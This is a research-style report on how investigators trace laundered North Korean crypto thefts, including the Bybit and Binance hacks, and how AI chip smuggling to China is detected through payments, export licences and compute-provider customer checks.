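Bridges and swap services move value between blockchains. A bridge typically locks up coins on one blockchain and issues matching tokens on another. A swap service takes in one currency and pays out another from a pool that other users have filled. The trail on the first blockchain ends at the service, and the investigator has to find the payout on the second by its time and amount. If $17,000 of ether goes in and $16,950 of bitcoin comes out a minute later, the two payments are probably halves of the same swap. Some services publish both halves of each swap, so the investigator doesn't have to infer the match.

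The thieves still have only cryptocurrency at this point. To get dollars or yuan they need a buyer, and the large exchanges check their customers, so they can sell privately to an over-the-counter broker instead. The broker might take $1 million of bitcoin and pay a little less in yuan, either in cash or to a bank account the seller names. The blockchain records the bitcoin reaching an address but not the yuan payment. The broker then sells the bitcoin to other customers, who may know nothing about the theft, so tracing the coins further no longer leads to the thieves.

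A payment firm can do the same on a larger scale, because it holds accounts for many customers and can move money between them on its own books. The best-known example is Cambodia's Huione Group, which Segye Ilbo, a South Korean newspaper, linked to the country's large online fraud business. The group reportedly deposited at least $400 million at Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, in 2024 and 2025. According to DL News, a cryptocurrency news site, FinCEN has blacklisted the group's subsidiary Huione Pay, which is accused of helping to launder $37.6 million stolen from companies including DMM Bitcoin, Atomic Wallet and CoinsPaid.

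Even if all of that $37.6 million had gone through Binance, it would be less than a tenth of the group's deposits there. Huione was probably useful to thieves for this reason, since anyone who dealt with it saw mostly other customers' money. A FinCEN blacklisting can cut a firm off from American banks, and foreign banks that need dollars tend to avoid the firm too. But blacklisting doesn't reveal which customers were working for North Korea. An investigator would need Huione's ledger to identify them, and the Cambodian authorities are best placed to demand it.

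### Bybit, February 2025

In February 2025 hackers took about $1.5 billion in ether from Bybit, an exchange based in Dubai. They intercepted a seemingly routine transfer from a "cold" wallet, which an exchange keeps offline for safety. An analyst at the Swiss bank Julius Baer told AP that the attackers had built a near-identical copy of the platform Bybit trusted. The people approving the transfer saw what they expected, and the ether went to an unknown address.

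Bybit offered $140 million in bounties for tracing the coins and getting other exchanges to freeze them. Ether has no issuer who can block it, so the coins could be frozen only once they reached a company willing to do so. Within days the FBI blamed North Korea and warned that the hackers were "proceeding rapidly". They had already exchanged some of the ether for bitcoin and other currencies, and had spread the proceeds across thousands of addresses on several blockchains.

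The hackers used THORChain, a swap service, to turn ether into bitcoin. In November 2025 the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ) published records of about $900 million of the stolen ether, about 60 per cent of the theft, reaching five accounts at Binance. According to Segye Ilbo's summary of the findings, trading between the accounts and THORChain rose sharply during the ten days when the laundering is thought to have taken place. Over ten days, $900 million averages $90 million a day. Jonathan Reiter, who runs the tracing company ChainArgos, said the stolen ether was the only source that could explain so much trading at that time.

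It isn't clear whether the five accounts belonged to North Korea. A swap leaves the stolen coins with whoever supplied the bitcoin. As the hackers put ether into THORChain's pool and took bitcoin out, ether would have become slightly cheaper there than on the big exchanges, and traders could profit by buying it and reselling it at Binance. The accounts may therefore have belonged to these traders, who may or may not have guessed where the ether came from. Binance's customer files could show who owned the accounts, but further blockchain analysis won't.

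Binance said that it acts when it finds wrongdoing and that cryptocurrency technology makes it impossible to block a deposit. An exchange can't stop people from sending coins to its addresses, but it can decline to credit the deposit to the customer or stop the customer from withdrawing the proceeds. Reiter thought that even a faulty monitoring tool would have flagged the trades, and he is probably right, because they averaged $18 million a day for each account.

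Much less is known about how the money became cash. DL News reported that a partner in Hong Kong had helped convert more than $100 million linked to Bybit, and that Russian brokers had cashed out at least $60 million in stolen assets. The Hong Kong sum is about 7 per cent of what the hackers took. They may have cashed out much more through unidentified brokers, or may still hold a large part of it.

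### Binance, October 2026

On 29 October 2026 Binance suffered a theft four times as large. About $6.36 billion left the exchange's wallets on ten blockchains, most of it in about 20 minutes, according to TRM Labs' *North Korea Has Stolen USD 12.8 Billion in Crypto*. The money came from "hot" wallets, which an exchange keeps online so that it can pay customers quickly. Fully containing the attack took nearly four hours, according to *Shifting Crypto Fund Management Risks After Binance Hack* (Oza, Araneo and Rothschild, 2026).

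The attackers had prepared for months. The tracing company Elliptic found that a Binance engineer had installed a doctored copy of an AI programming tool in June, and that attackers had posed as recruiters in September. Elliptic put the loss at $6.43 billion across 11 blockchains. Binance set aside $6.34 billion of its own money to cover the loss and promised that its customers would lose nothing.

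The FBI blamed North Korea on 31 October and named TraderTraitor, the group it had also held responsible for the Bybit theft. TRM Labs had already reached the same conclusion. Later that day President Trump told reporters, "We don't know if it's North Korea," according to Prothom Alo's *FBI says North Korea behind USD 6b crypto theft from Binance* (2026). He said the government was still learning about the theft and, in the remarks the newspaper quoted, gave no reason to doubt the FBI. In November the Justice Department publicly attributed the theft to North Korea in statements about its court actions. North Korea denies involvement.

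An exchange can block stolen coins without knowing who stole them, so Trump's doubt about who stole them did not have to delay the recovery. It would have mattered more for sanctions, which require a link to North Korea.

#### What could be frozen

How much of the stolen cryptocurrency anyone could save depended mainly on which currencies the hackers had taken. *FBI says North Korea responsible for $6bn crypto hack* (Anews, 2026) reports that these included bitcoin, ether and the stablecoins Tether and USD Coin. A stablecoin issuer can usually freeze the tokens at an address by adding it to a block list. TRM Labs believed that the hackers had hurried to avoid such freezes. The FBI saw them converting the stolen funds mainly into ether, which has no issuer to freeze it.

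By 30 October, the day after the theft, stablecoin issuers and the Arbitrum Security Council had frozen nearly $2.7 billion, about 42 per cent of the total. The council has emergency powers over Arbitrum, a network built on top of Ethereum. TRM Labs calculated that the attackers still held $2.4 billion, all of it in assets with no issuer to freeze them.

These two sums leave nearly $1.3 billion of the original loss unexplained. The hackers may have lost part of it when they converted the stolen tokens. Binance described about a tenth of the tokens as hard to buy back in quantity. Such tokens are also hard to sell, so the hackers probably got poor prices for them. Bitcoin, ether and Binance's own token also fell by between 5 and 10 per cent on the news. The hackers may have moved some of the rest to addresses that TRM Labs was not counting.

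A freeze does not return the money to its owner. On 12 November the US Justice Department announced that it had court authority to seize or restrain more than $1.2 billion of the frozen coins. The FBI described this money as already seized, but the department was more careful, since restrained coins may only be barred from moving. The Korea Times' *FBI says US has seized $1.2 bil. worth of cryptocurrency stolen* (2026) explained that the government usually then files a forfeiture claim, and a judge decides who has a right to the funds. On 23 November the department filed for forfeiture of over $1.1 billion (US Department of Justice, *United States Files Action to Recover More Than $1 Billion in Cryptocurrency*, 2026).

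On 18 November, Binance also obtained a worldwide order from a court in Abu Dhabi that restricts dealings in the stolen assets, up to a value of $6.5 billion. That limit gives little indication of how much Binance will recover. According to Coin Insider's *Abu Dhabi Court Authorizes Blockchain-Based Legal Notices*, Binance's lawyers had identified about 26,000 addresses holding stolen coins. Because the addresses' owners were unknown, the court let Binance serve legal notices by sending them small blockchain transactions with text in English, Korean and Chinese.

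A notice is unlikely to deter the hackers, and it cannot stop whoever holds the keys from moving bitcoin. The order is useful against companies because, according to Binance, some issuers and other businesses would not return frozen assets without formal legal authority. Exchanges can also now check deposits against the list. The court scheduled a hearing for 1 December on a separate order based on Binance's claim to own the stolen assets. Where the hackers have mixed those assets with other people's coins, the choice between dividing them proportionally and applying a first-in, first-out rule may decide who gets paid.

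#### The coins nobody could freeze

The unfrozen money began moving faster in the second half of November. From 17 November, about 488,000 ether, worth $830 million, left the launderers' main wallets, according to Elliptic figures reported in Infobae's *Hackers norcoreanos usan plataformas cripto poco conocidas* (2026). The launderers had already exchanged about 125,000 of this, worth $210 million, for bitcoin. By then the whole operation had involved more than 27,000 wallets, some 55 services and about 90,000 transactions on 16 blockchains. The launderers had automated much of the work, so they could create new addresses much faster than a person could examine them.

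Howcroft's *North Korean launderers turn to little-known crypto services to move Binance haul* cites estimates by Chainalysis and Elliptic that more than $600 million passed through THORChain. Elliptic warned that the estimate might count some money more than once. If the same $50 million goes through a service twice, it counts as $100 million, though the thieves still have only $50 million.

A person using the name Kruw coordinated coinjoins that took in at least 6,330 bitcoin, worth $389 million. Elliptic also gave a lower total of $342 million for all coinjoins, which probably comes from an earlier count. Both totals exceed the $210 million of ether exchanged for bitcoin since 17 November, so some of the mixed bitcoin must have come from the original theft or from earlier swaps.

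The FBI had published the hackers' addresses on 31 October and asked services, including the operators of the computers that run THORChain, to block them. Ari Redbord of TRM Labs called it "pretty extraordinary" for the FBI to single out a service. THORChain says it does not censor transactions or check who its customers are. TRM Labs estimated that THORChain had earned up to $1 million in fees from the stolen funds. THORChain's co-founder Chad Barraford said that 98 per cent of its trading was for people's own financial freedom, and that criminals would go elsewhere if it closed.

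Another co-founder, who posts as JP Thor, argued on X that "It's not laundering if you can track where it went!!!" He has a point about the technology, because investigators could follow many of the swaps. But the hackers exchanged a currency that was awkward to spend in large amounts for bitcoin, which they could put through a coinjoin. Tracing the money is of little help to Binance if nobody along the route is willing or able to stop it.

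By late November the issuers had frozen about $2.85 billion, according to Reuters. The Justice Department's total of over $2.9 billion also included money seized or returned. Elliptic believed the launderers had not yet cashed out the great majority of the stolen funds, and Redbord thought the laundering could take months or even years. He added that North Korea didn't need to cash out much for the theft to be worthwhile. A tenth of the money still in circulation would be about $345 million, close to the MSMT's lower estimate of what all the country's remote IT workers earned in 2024.

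### Where the broker's records take over

Even after a coinjoin, launderers who want cash have to sell their coins to someone, such as an over-the-counter broker. Investigators may be able to watch coins arrive at a wallet they already know belongs to a broker. The blockchain shows the time and amount of the transfer, but investigators need other people's records for the rest.

If a broker receives 10 bitcoin, worth about $615,000, his messages would show who sold them and which bank account the seller asked him to pay. His bank statement would show a slightly smaller sum leaving, probably within a day or two. The receiving bank would have the account holder's papers, which may lead to another front company. The Panel did something similar when it matched Glocom's cash deposits in Pyongyang to payments the company's banker arranged in Hong Kong. The method is weaker if the broker pays in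 several instalments or from a relative's account, and it may fail if he pays in cash.

The MSMT has tried to join the two kinds of record. Its October 2025 report names six Chinese over-the-counter traders, and the annexes list bank accounts from 2019 for one of them, Wu Huihui. The annexes also list bitcoin addresses that a Hong Kong trader controlled and others belonging to North Korea's First Credit Bank. The MSMT also found that North Korea had used at least fifteen Chinese banks to launder money from IT work or cryptocurrency thefts. A bank could compare these details with its own customer files. Outside researchers can follow the bitcoin addresses but cannot see who received money from Wu's accounts.

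A broker can also take a North Korean buyer's bitcoin and pay his Chinese supplier directly in yuan, much as North Korean banks' agents in China settled their customers' bills. No New York bank is involved. Some purchases don't require a broker, since North Korean officials have also made deals in stablecoins. The supplier's records would show what a stablecoin payment was for, and the issuer could still freeze the tokens if it learned of the deal in time.

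The London defence institute RUSI warned in *North Korea turns to crime networks, mules to launder stolen crypto* (2026) that the proceeds can pass through organised crime groups and cash-based systems. Investigators therefore need police informants and bank files as well as blockchain software.

Investigators have the best chance of tracing stolen coins when the coins pass between companies that keep customer files. The ICIJ traced more than $700,000 from accounts at Coinbase, an American exchange, to an address at Binance that the US Treasury had attributed to a money launderer for Mexico's Sinaloa cartel. Investigators in that case could ask both exchanges who their customers were. A broker in Dandong may keep his only records on a phone, and unless the Chinese police seize it, outsiders will be able to trace the coins only to the address where they arrived.

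## AI chips and servers bought through intermediaries

AI chip smugglers have often done less to disguise their payments than North Korea's agents did. In several American cases, prosecutors say that money came by ordinary bank transfer from China or Hong Kong to a US company that claimed the chips were for customers elsewhere. Bank records can expose small intermediaries like these, but they are less useful when the intermediary is a large company that could plausibly use the servers itself, or when the sale is legal.

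### Which sales need a licence

The US Commerce Department has required a licence to export the most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. It tightened the rules a year later, as Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules Modifying And Reinforcing The Restrictions* (2023) explained. The rules now cover chips whose total performance passes a threshold. They also cover chips with high performance for their size, because a buyer could otherwise combine many small chips to match a large one. Nvidia's A100, H100, H200 and B200 fall under the controls.

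The 2023 rules also extended the licence requirement to more than forty countries, and to any company in the world whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China or another country under a US arms embargo. A Singaporean company could still buy the chips without a licence, but a Singaporean subsidiary of a Chinese company could not. Sellers therefore had to find out who owned their customers, which company registers do not always show.

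On 16 November 2026 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the controls, released a rule that took effect three days later. According to the law firm Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), advanced chips now need a licence to go to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, with an exception for certain American buyers who meet reporting requirements. Shipments to the United Arab Emirates also need a licence unless only preapproved companies take part. The law firm A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) reports that BIS chose the five countries because it saw an unacceptable risk of diversion there, meaning that buyers would send the chips on to China or another restricted country. The rule also covers foreign data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies.

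In the text explaining the rule, BIS also gave a broad reading of the older test based on the parent company. It wrote that a licence had always been necessary if a Chinese-owned company bought the chips, directly or indirectly, even if they went to somebody else. BIS advised companies that had read the test more narrowly to report their own violations.

The United States allows some advanced chips to go to China. In late 2025 President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200 there, which is powerful but no longer its best chip. Nvidia must apply to the Commerce Department for licences, which the department grants case by case, according to HeadTopics' *US Adds AI Chip License Rules for Five Nations, Blacklists Megaspeed*. According to figures released by a committee of the House of Representatives, the administration approved shipments of nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese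 companies between December 2025 and May 2026, though fewer may have been delivered.

These approvals make payments harder to interpret. In 2024 a Chinese company that paid for H200s was probably breaking the law, or helping someone else break it. Now an investigator has to check the payment against a licence, which names the buyer and the quantity.

### Wires from China

The Justice Department's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025) announced charges against four people accused of smuggling Nvidia chips to China. Two of them, Hon Ning Ho and Cham Li, owned Janford Realtor, a company in Tampa, Florida, that had never handled a property deal. A third, Brian Raymond, allegedly supplied the chips through his Alabama electronics company, an authorised seller of Nvidia processors, according to Fortune (2025).

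Prosecutors say the group exported 400 A100 chips to China between October 2024 and January 2025, using a smuggling route through Malaysia and Thailand. Investigators stopped two more shipments, one of ten supercomputers containing H100 chips and one of 50 separate H200s. When it announced the charges, the department did not explain what first made investigators suspicious.

The bank records are the prosecution's main evidence of who paid. More than $3.89 million came by wire from China. According to *Tech company CTO and others indicted for exporting Nvidia chips to China*, two Chinese companies sent money to Janford and the Alabama supplier, and the indictment lists nine transfers. Ho faces nine counts of money laundering, probably one for each transfer. The defendants also allegedly paid each other commissions, which would help prosecutors connect each person to particular sales.

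*Federal authorities take down criminal network smuggling Nvidia GPUs to China* (Maruccia, 2025) reported that Janford paid Raymond about $2 million. Gregory Kehoe, the US attorney in Tampa, asked why a realty company was sending processors to Malaysia and Thailand, according to FOX 13's *Two Tampa men indicted for fencing advanced computer parts to China*. But the company's name may have helped it receive the money. Foreigners often buy property in Florida, so a bank could easily mistake a wire from China to a realty company for a house purchase. Its payments to an electronics supplier were much odder.

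American law treats sending money into the United States to promote certain crimes as money laundering, even if the sender earned the money honestly. Prosecutors therefore only have to connect the nine transfers to an unlicensed export. This is easier than proving a link to a weapons programme, as prosecutors had to in the Chinpo Shipping case, because an export has a date, a declared destination and a countable cargo. The charges against the four are still unproven, as the Justice Department stressed.

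Firmer evidence comes from Houston, where Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty to smuggling and unlawful exports in October 2025. Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips, according to *U.S. authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of Texas. Hsu and his company received more than $50 million in wires that originated in China, less than a third of the chips' value. The buyers may not have paid for shipments that never left, or may have sent the rest through companies in other countries.

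In a connected case, prosecutors allege that warehouse workers in the United States replaced Nvidia's labels with labels for a made-up brand, "SANDKYAN". The false labels might get the chips past customs, but they would not change the record of who paid for them.

Payments can also contradict what an exporter says about its customers. Prosecutors in California accused two people who ran ALX Solutions, a company founded soon after the first controls, of sending H100s and other chips to China. The company made more than 20 shipments to Singapore and Malaysia. The payments came from companies in Hong Kong and China, not from the customers it had named, according to a Ukrainian news report, Mezha's *У США заарештували двох громадян Китаю за контрабанду найсучасніших ШІ-чипів NVIDIA*. The Panel had found a similar mismatch between buyer and payer with the generators that Dutch customs stopped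 on their way to North Korea.

Violating the export control law carries up to 20 years in prison, but in June 2026 a federal court in California sentenced a Chinese national to a year and a day for conspiring to export AI chips to China (Clough 2026, *Chinese National Gets 1 Year In AI Chip Export Scheme*).

### The dummy servers

In March 2026 federal prosecutors in Manhattan charged three men over a much larger scheme. The Vanguard USA's *Broker pleads guilty in $2.5B Nvidia server diversion case* summarises the indictment. A company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025 from an American manufacturer, widely believed to be Super Micro Computer. Prosecutors allege that the servers were repacked in unmarked boxes and sent on to China. They value the servers diverted between late April and mid-May 2025 alone at about $510 million or more, so the total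 could be much higher.

Wally Liaw, a co-founder of Super Micro, has pleaded not guilty. Steven Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office, is a fugitive. The third defendant, Taiwanese broker Willy Sun, pleaded guilty in October 2026 to obstructing justice and to conspiring to violate export controls, smuggle goods and defraud the United States. His plea is strong evidence that the smuggling happened, but no court has yet decided whether Liaw took part. Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro, which says it knew nothing of the scheme.

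News accounts of the case describe how the buyer got through inspections, but not how investigators first came to suspect it. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) reports that Super Micro's own compliance team recorded 2,107 servers in August 2025. Prosecutors allege that these were non-working dummies and that the real machines were already in China. On 18 December, the day before a Commerce Department inspection, a camera recorded Sun and others using a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers. During the inspection, Sun allegedly pretended to be an assistant at the buyer's law firm.

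The investigators who traced parts of North Korean rockets already had those parts. AI servers, by contrast, are inspected while the buyer still has them, and announcing an inspection gives the buyer time to move a serial-number sticker from one machine to another.

Payment records may not have helped the manufacturer's bank much either, since a company that orders servers is expected to pay for them. Investigators could have learned more from the money coming into the buyer's accounts. A data-centre company that buys $500 million of servers and rents them out might receive about $15 million a month from its customers for several years. If it secretly resold the servers instead, it would probably receive more than $500 million around the time of delivery. The buyer could hide this by having its Chinese customers pay a different company, but it would then have to explain where it got the money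 for its own orders.

Public reports give few details about these payments. EconoTimes reported that two accounts at Taiwan's Taishin Bank are frozen, but not whose money is in them. Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China* named Alibaba, the Chinese internet company, as the final recipient of the servers, by way of a company in Thailand. Alibaba denies receiving them. If prosecutors can show payments from Alibaba or a company acting for it, that would be good evidence against the denial.

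A buyer that diverts only some of its servers may not need dummy servers to pass an inspection. In a separate case, prosecutors in Keelung, Taiwan, charged nine people in August 2026 and alleged that 74 of 130 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips had entered China. If the other 56 were still at the location listed in the paperwork, an inspector who did not count them all could have missed the diversion.

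### A supplier's report and a government's suspicion

Greg Lui, a California businessman, was arrested in the autumn of 2026, accused of smuggling more than $300 million worth of servers to China through Malaysia and Singapore in 2023 and 2024. Law360's *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China* reported the arrest. Lui has pleaded not guilty.

In this case, a supplier may have reported the buyer to the authorities. According to the indictment, Lui's company bought 100 servers with H100 chips, worth more than $22 million, from an unnamed manufacturer. CBS News' *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* found that 2CRSi, the American branch of a French server maker, listed Lui's firm, Topmost, as an authorised partner. In November 2CRSi told shareholders that it had received a subpoena about "a customer that we ourselves had reported to the authorities".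 It did not name the customer, so the connection with Lui is likely but not certain. Nobody has accused 2CRSi of wrongdoing.

Topmost was a computer reseller, so a large order for servers fitted its business much better than it would have fitted Janford's. Most buyers in Malaysia and Singapore also did not need a licence until November 2026. 2CRSi would have had to know something about Topmost's customers to see a problem. The published accounts of the case mention no bank records.

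Megaspeed, a cloud computing company in Singapore, bought more than $4.8 billion worth of Nvidia chips in two years, according to The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026). On 16 November 2026, the US Commerce and Justice departments published a joint account of the investigation into the company, which Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026) sets out. Commerce opened the investigation in 2024, after its monitoring for diverted chips picked up suspicious activity. The departments gave no details of that activity.

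In May 2025 the Commerce Department asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June Commerce agents visited Megaspeed with Singaporean police and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list the same month. The Justice Department later took over the criminal investigation. Business Today noted that the departments had announced no charges against Megaspeed or Huang, but the departments said they had charged 17 people in six other chip-smuggling investigations. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

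The New York Times had found by 2025 that Megaspeed began as an offshore unit that 7Road created in Singapore in 2023, according to Shilov's *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI*. 7Road is a Chinese gaming and cloud firm whose investors included the Chinese state. Nvidia denied that Megaspeed had any ties to China. If 7Road was still the ultimate parent when Megaspeed bought its chips, the sales needed a licence whether or not the chips left Singapore or Malaysia. Company filings and records of payments for Megaspeed's shares could help show who owned it at the time.

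Critics complained about the government's delay. RedState's *Commerce Praises Lutnick While Dodging the Biggest Question in the Nvidia Scandal* (2026), from a conservative news site, cited Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that four agencies had wanted Megaspeed blacklisted for months but the decision belonged to Commerce. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations said the company had kept buying chips after Nvidia cut it off, and asked whether the ban had covered its subsidiaries. If a "no sell" list blocks only the companies named on it, it has the same weakness as a sanctions list.

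About a week after the joint statement, Commerce added Megaspeed and its Thai and Malaysian subsidiaries to the Entity List, a trade blacklist that blocks most sales of American technology to them. By then it had been investigating for about two years. RedState also reported that Singapore had held Huang's passport for eight months while seeking American help in tracing server shipments, and that two people familiar with the case described limited cooperation. The Panel often waited for governments to answer its letters, but in this case both governments had police powers and were investigating the same company.

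### Chinese-owned buyers in California

CBS News also found companies that had bought Nvidia's most advanced chips in the United States without hiding who owned them. RiCloud AI, a data-centre company in San Jose, became an Nvidia partner within ten weeks of incorporating. Its parent, Yuxing InfoTech, is based in Shenzhen and listed in Hong Kong. The American government has not accused either company of wrongdoing.

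Aivres, a California server maker, used to share the name of its Chinese parent, Inspur, but changed it after the United States blacklisted several Inspur companies in China in March 2023. Aivres is not on the blacklist and is still a top-level Nvidia partner. Between April 2024 and February 2026 it exported at least $5.6 billion worth of technology to Southeast Asia, according to a New York Times analysis of trade records. About $3 billion of this was for computers with Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H200. Aivres's chips went to Megaspeed and another company in Malaysia, Aolani.

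A sale inside the United States is not an export, so a Chinese-owned company in California can buy the chips without a licence, but it may need one to ship them abroad. If BIS applies its broad reading of the parent test, the company may need a licence to export servers to any destination. Some past exports that companies had thought were legal would then be illegal, and a court may eventually have to decide whether the old rule covered them.

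MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten* describes the exception to the new licence rule for the five countries as open to companies with either their headquarters or their ultimate parent in the United States. A Chinese-owned company with its head office in San Jose might seem to qualify, but the separate test based on the ultimate parent should still cover it.

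This year RiCloud agreed to lease 300 servers with B300 chips, for $120 million, to Agencia Comercial Spirits, a Taiwanese company known mainly for selling whisky. Agencia's chairman, Li Qiang, also chairs RiCloud's parent. Agencia said it moved into data centres as part of a review of opportunities outside its whisky business. Companies do change their business, but the lease is worth almost 200 times Agencia's 2025 net income of $609,000, so a supplier would have good reason to ask who was financing it and who would use the servers.

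Nvidia's accounts show how the choice of address changes where sales appear to go. The company used to report sales by the customer's billing address, which put nearly half of its 2024 chip sales in the United States, 18 per cent in Singapore and 13 per cent in China. In November 2025 it switched to the location of the customer's headquarters, which CBS News reported moved an extra $7.9 billion of 2024 sales to China. Many of these sales were probably legal, since Nvidia can sell less powerful chips to Chinese companies without a special licence. But a bank or investigator relying on billing addresses would have missed these Chinese buyers.

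### Checks that sellers could make

Nvidia sells some chips directly, but many go through server makers, distributors and a large number of small resellers. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) explains that Nvidia and the server makers are not liable for what a reseller does unless they have "knowledge" that it intends to divert the chips. Sellers have to ask questions when they see warning signs, and cannot avoid liability by choosing not to find out. Foreign resellers are also liable under American law, but the United States may need another government's help to see their records or arrest them.

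Avellar and Grunewald propose stronger know-your-customer checks before export. Sellers would use specialised software to search company filings and other public records for hidden owners and links to companies on the Entity List. They rate this as moderately effective, and note that it cannot monitor buyers after a sale. The checks should work well in a case like RiCloud's, where the parent is public, and might have prompted questions about Megaspeed's origin. They would be less effective against Super Micro's customer if that company's shareholders had no visible tie to China.

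They also suggest comparing the customer's stated use of the chips with its line of business. They rate this check as less effective, presumably because a smuggler can choose a company whose stated business fits the order. Janford would have failed the check, but a reseller such as Topmost would have passed.

Independent auditors could then confirm that sellers had done the checks properly. No scheme for accrediting such auditors exists yet, and BIS, with too few staff and outdated technology, cannot do the work alone. The administration has asked Congress for $450 million for BIS in the 2027 financial year, which Avellar and Grunewald think would still not be enough.

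The November rule already requires some of this. An exporter selling to a foreign data centre must obtain and keep records of the data centre's checks on its customers, including whether Chinese companies own or control any of them, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). If the data centre can't or won't supply these records, the law presumes that the exporter knew of a prohibited use, according to Holland & Knight. The exporter therefore has a strong reason to reject vague answers, but still depends on the data centre to tell the truth.

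Sellers also have a financial reason not to check their customers too closely. 2CRSi's American revenue fell from $201 million to $4.7 million in 2026. The fall may have other causes, but if a few large customers provided most of its sales, reporting one of them cost it a lot of revenue. A seller that asks fewer questions might keep such customers, which is the best argument for outside audits.

Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors check the identity of the people present, test whether the servers work and look for tampered stickers. Inspectors also need a list of the equipment that should be there. BIS holds records of shipments, but most buyers do not have to report their current stock. Data centres with a special BIS approval had to keep inventory logs and report twice a year, but the November rule abolished that approval along with the Biden administration's unenforced worldwide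 licence rule.

Comparing the payer with the declared customer would add little work to these checks, but the manufacturer is often poorly placed to do it. In the Janford case, most of the supplier's money came from a company in Florida. Janford's bank could see wires arriving from China and payments going out for electronics, but it had no reason to know that the goods were going to Malaysia. Customs officials had the declared destination but not the bank statements. An investigator with both records could have matched a wire to a shipment by date and value.

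## Renting computing power under another name

A company that rents AI chips doesn't take delivery of them, so there is no customs declaration to compare with its payments. The chips can stay in a Malaysian data centre, with their original serial numbers, while engineers in Shanghai use them over the internet. The customer pays a monthly bill for cloud compute, as many ordinary businesses do. Even if an inspector had found all of Megaspeed's servers in place, they would still have had to find out who was using them.

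Many of these rentals also appeared to be lawful. For years a Chinese company that could not buy an H100 could rent time on one abroad under its own name, so it had little reason to hide its identity. In November 2026 the United States began requiring licences for large rentals of this kind, which gives customers a motive to use front companies.

### What the provider and the bank can see

Cloud providers charge by the hour, so they know which chips a customer used, how many and for how long. They also know how the chips are connected, and can measure how much data goes in and out. The IP addresses a customer logs in from usually give a rough location. The customer's bank sees none of this, so it can't tell from a $900,000 invoice whether the customer rented 500 AI chips or stored a film archive.

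Providers usually can't see what their customers are computing. They promise confidentiality in their contracts, and some encrypt the work so that their staff can't read it. They may not be able to tell whether thousands of chips are training a new model or answering questions with a finished one. Log-in locations can also mislead, because a customer can connect through a computer in another country, as North Korea's remote workers did with laptops in Arizona.

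A customer's bank knows more about its money than the computing provider does. Suppose a software company in Singapore with four employees rents $10 million worth of computing a year. The provider knows that the company pays on time, but the bank can also see that it has no sales and that a firm in Hong Kong sends it just enough each month to cover the bill. The provider would learn this only if it asked for the company's accounts. The Hong Kong firm may be an investor, since many start-ups are funded this way, but an investigator would know to look into it next.

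### The proposal to copy the banks

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed that the US government make cloud companies check their largest customers, much as banks check theirs. Microsoft had already called for something similar. The provider would collect a customer's registration papers and the names, birth dates, home addresses and identity numbers of its beneficial owners. It would check these details against government registers, ask what the computing was for and look into anyone the customer sublet it to.

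The duty would apply only above a threshold, which Egan and Heim suggested setting at the amount of computing used to train GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time. They measured computing in operations, the individual calculations a chip performs. A provider can estimate a customer's total by multiplying the hours billed for each chip by the chip's speed, without looking at the customer's code or data. It would flag the customer internally at 50 per cent of the threshold and again at 80 per cent. At the threshold it would have to finish the checks or cut the customer off.

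Providers would also report customers who matched a "high-risk" profile to the government. Egan and Heim listed possible signs of high risk, including log-ins from a country of concern, large data transfers to or from one, and funding from an unclear source. A provider that asked about unclear funding would be seeking information the bank already has.

Opponents of a ban on renting computing power to Chinese companies argued that it would push those customers towards other suppliers. They also argued that a provider can stop a rental at any time, while a government can't recall an exported chip. This is a good argument for renting over selling, but cutting off a customer does not take back a model it has already trained and downloaded.

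The history of the banking rules suggests that such a scheme would need penalties. According to Egan and Heim, American banks largely ignored their duty to report large cash transactions from 1972 until 1985, when a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston led to a sharp rise in reports.

### What the law requires at the end of 2026

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule similar to part of this scheme. It would have required American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers and their beneficial owners, make sure that foreign resellers did the same, and report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. The identity checks were based on an order that President Trump signed in January 2021, and the reporting requirement on one that President Biden signed in 2023. Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, before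 the department had issued a final rule, and the department doesn't appear to have issued one since.

In May 2025 the department published guidance advising companies that sell AI chips to be wary of customers that had bought few or no advanced chips before the first controls of October 2022, and of data centres that could not show they had the power and cooling to run the chips they had ordered. It also warned that supplying a data centre could require a licence if the seller knew that a Chinese company would use the chips to train models for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. Guidance creates no new duties, but a seller that disregards a published warning sign will find it harder to claim that it did not know.

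Renting computing power had long been outside the export rules. The law firm Wiley, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), traced this position to a 2009 BIS opinion, which the bureau reaffirmed in 2014. BIS reasoned that the provider ships nothing to the user.

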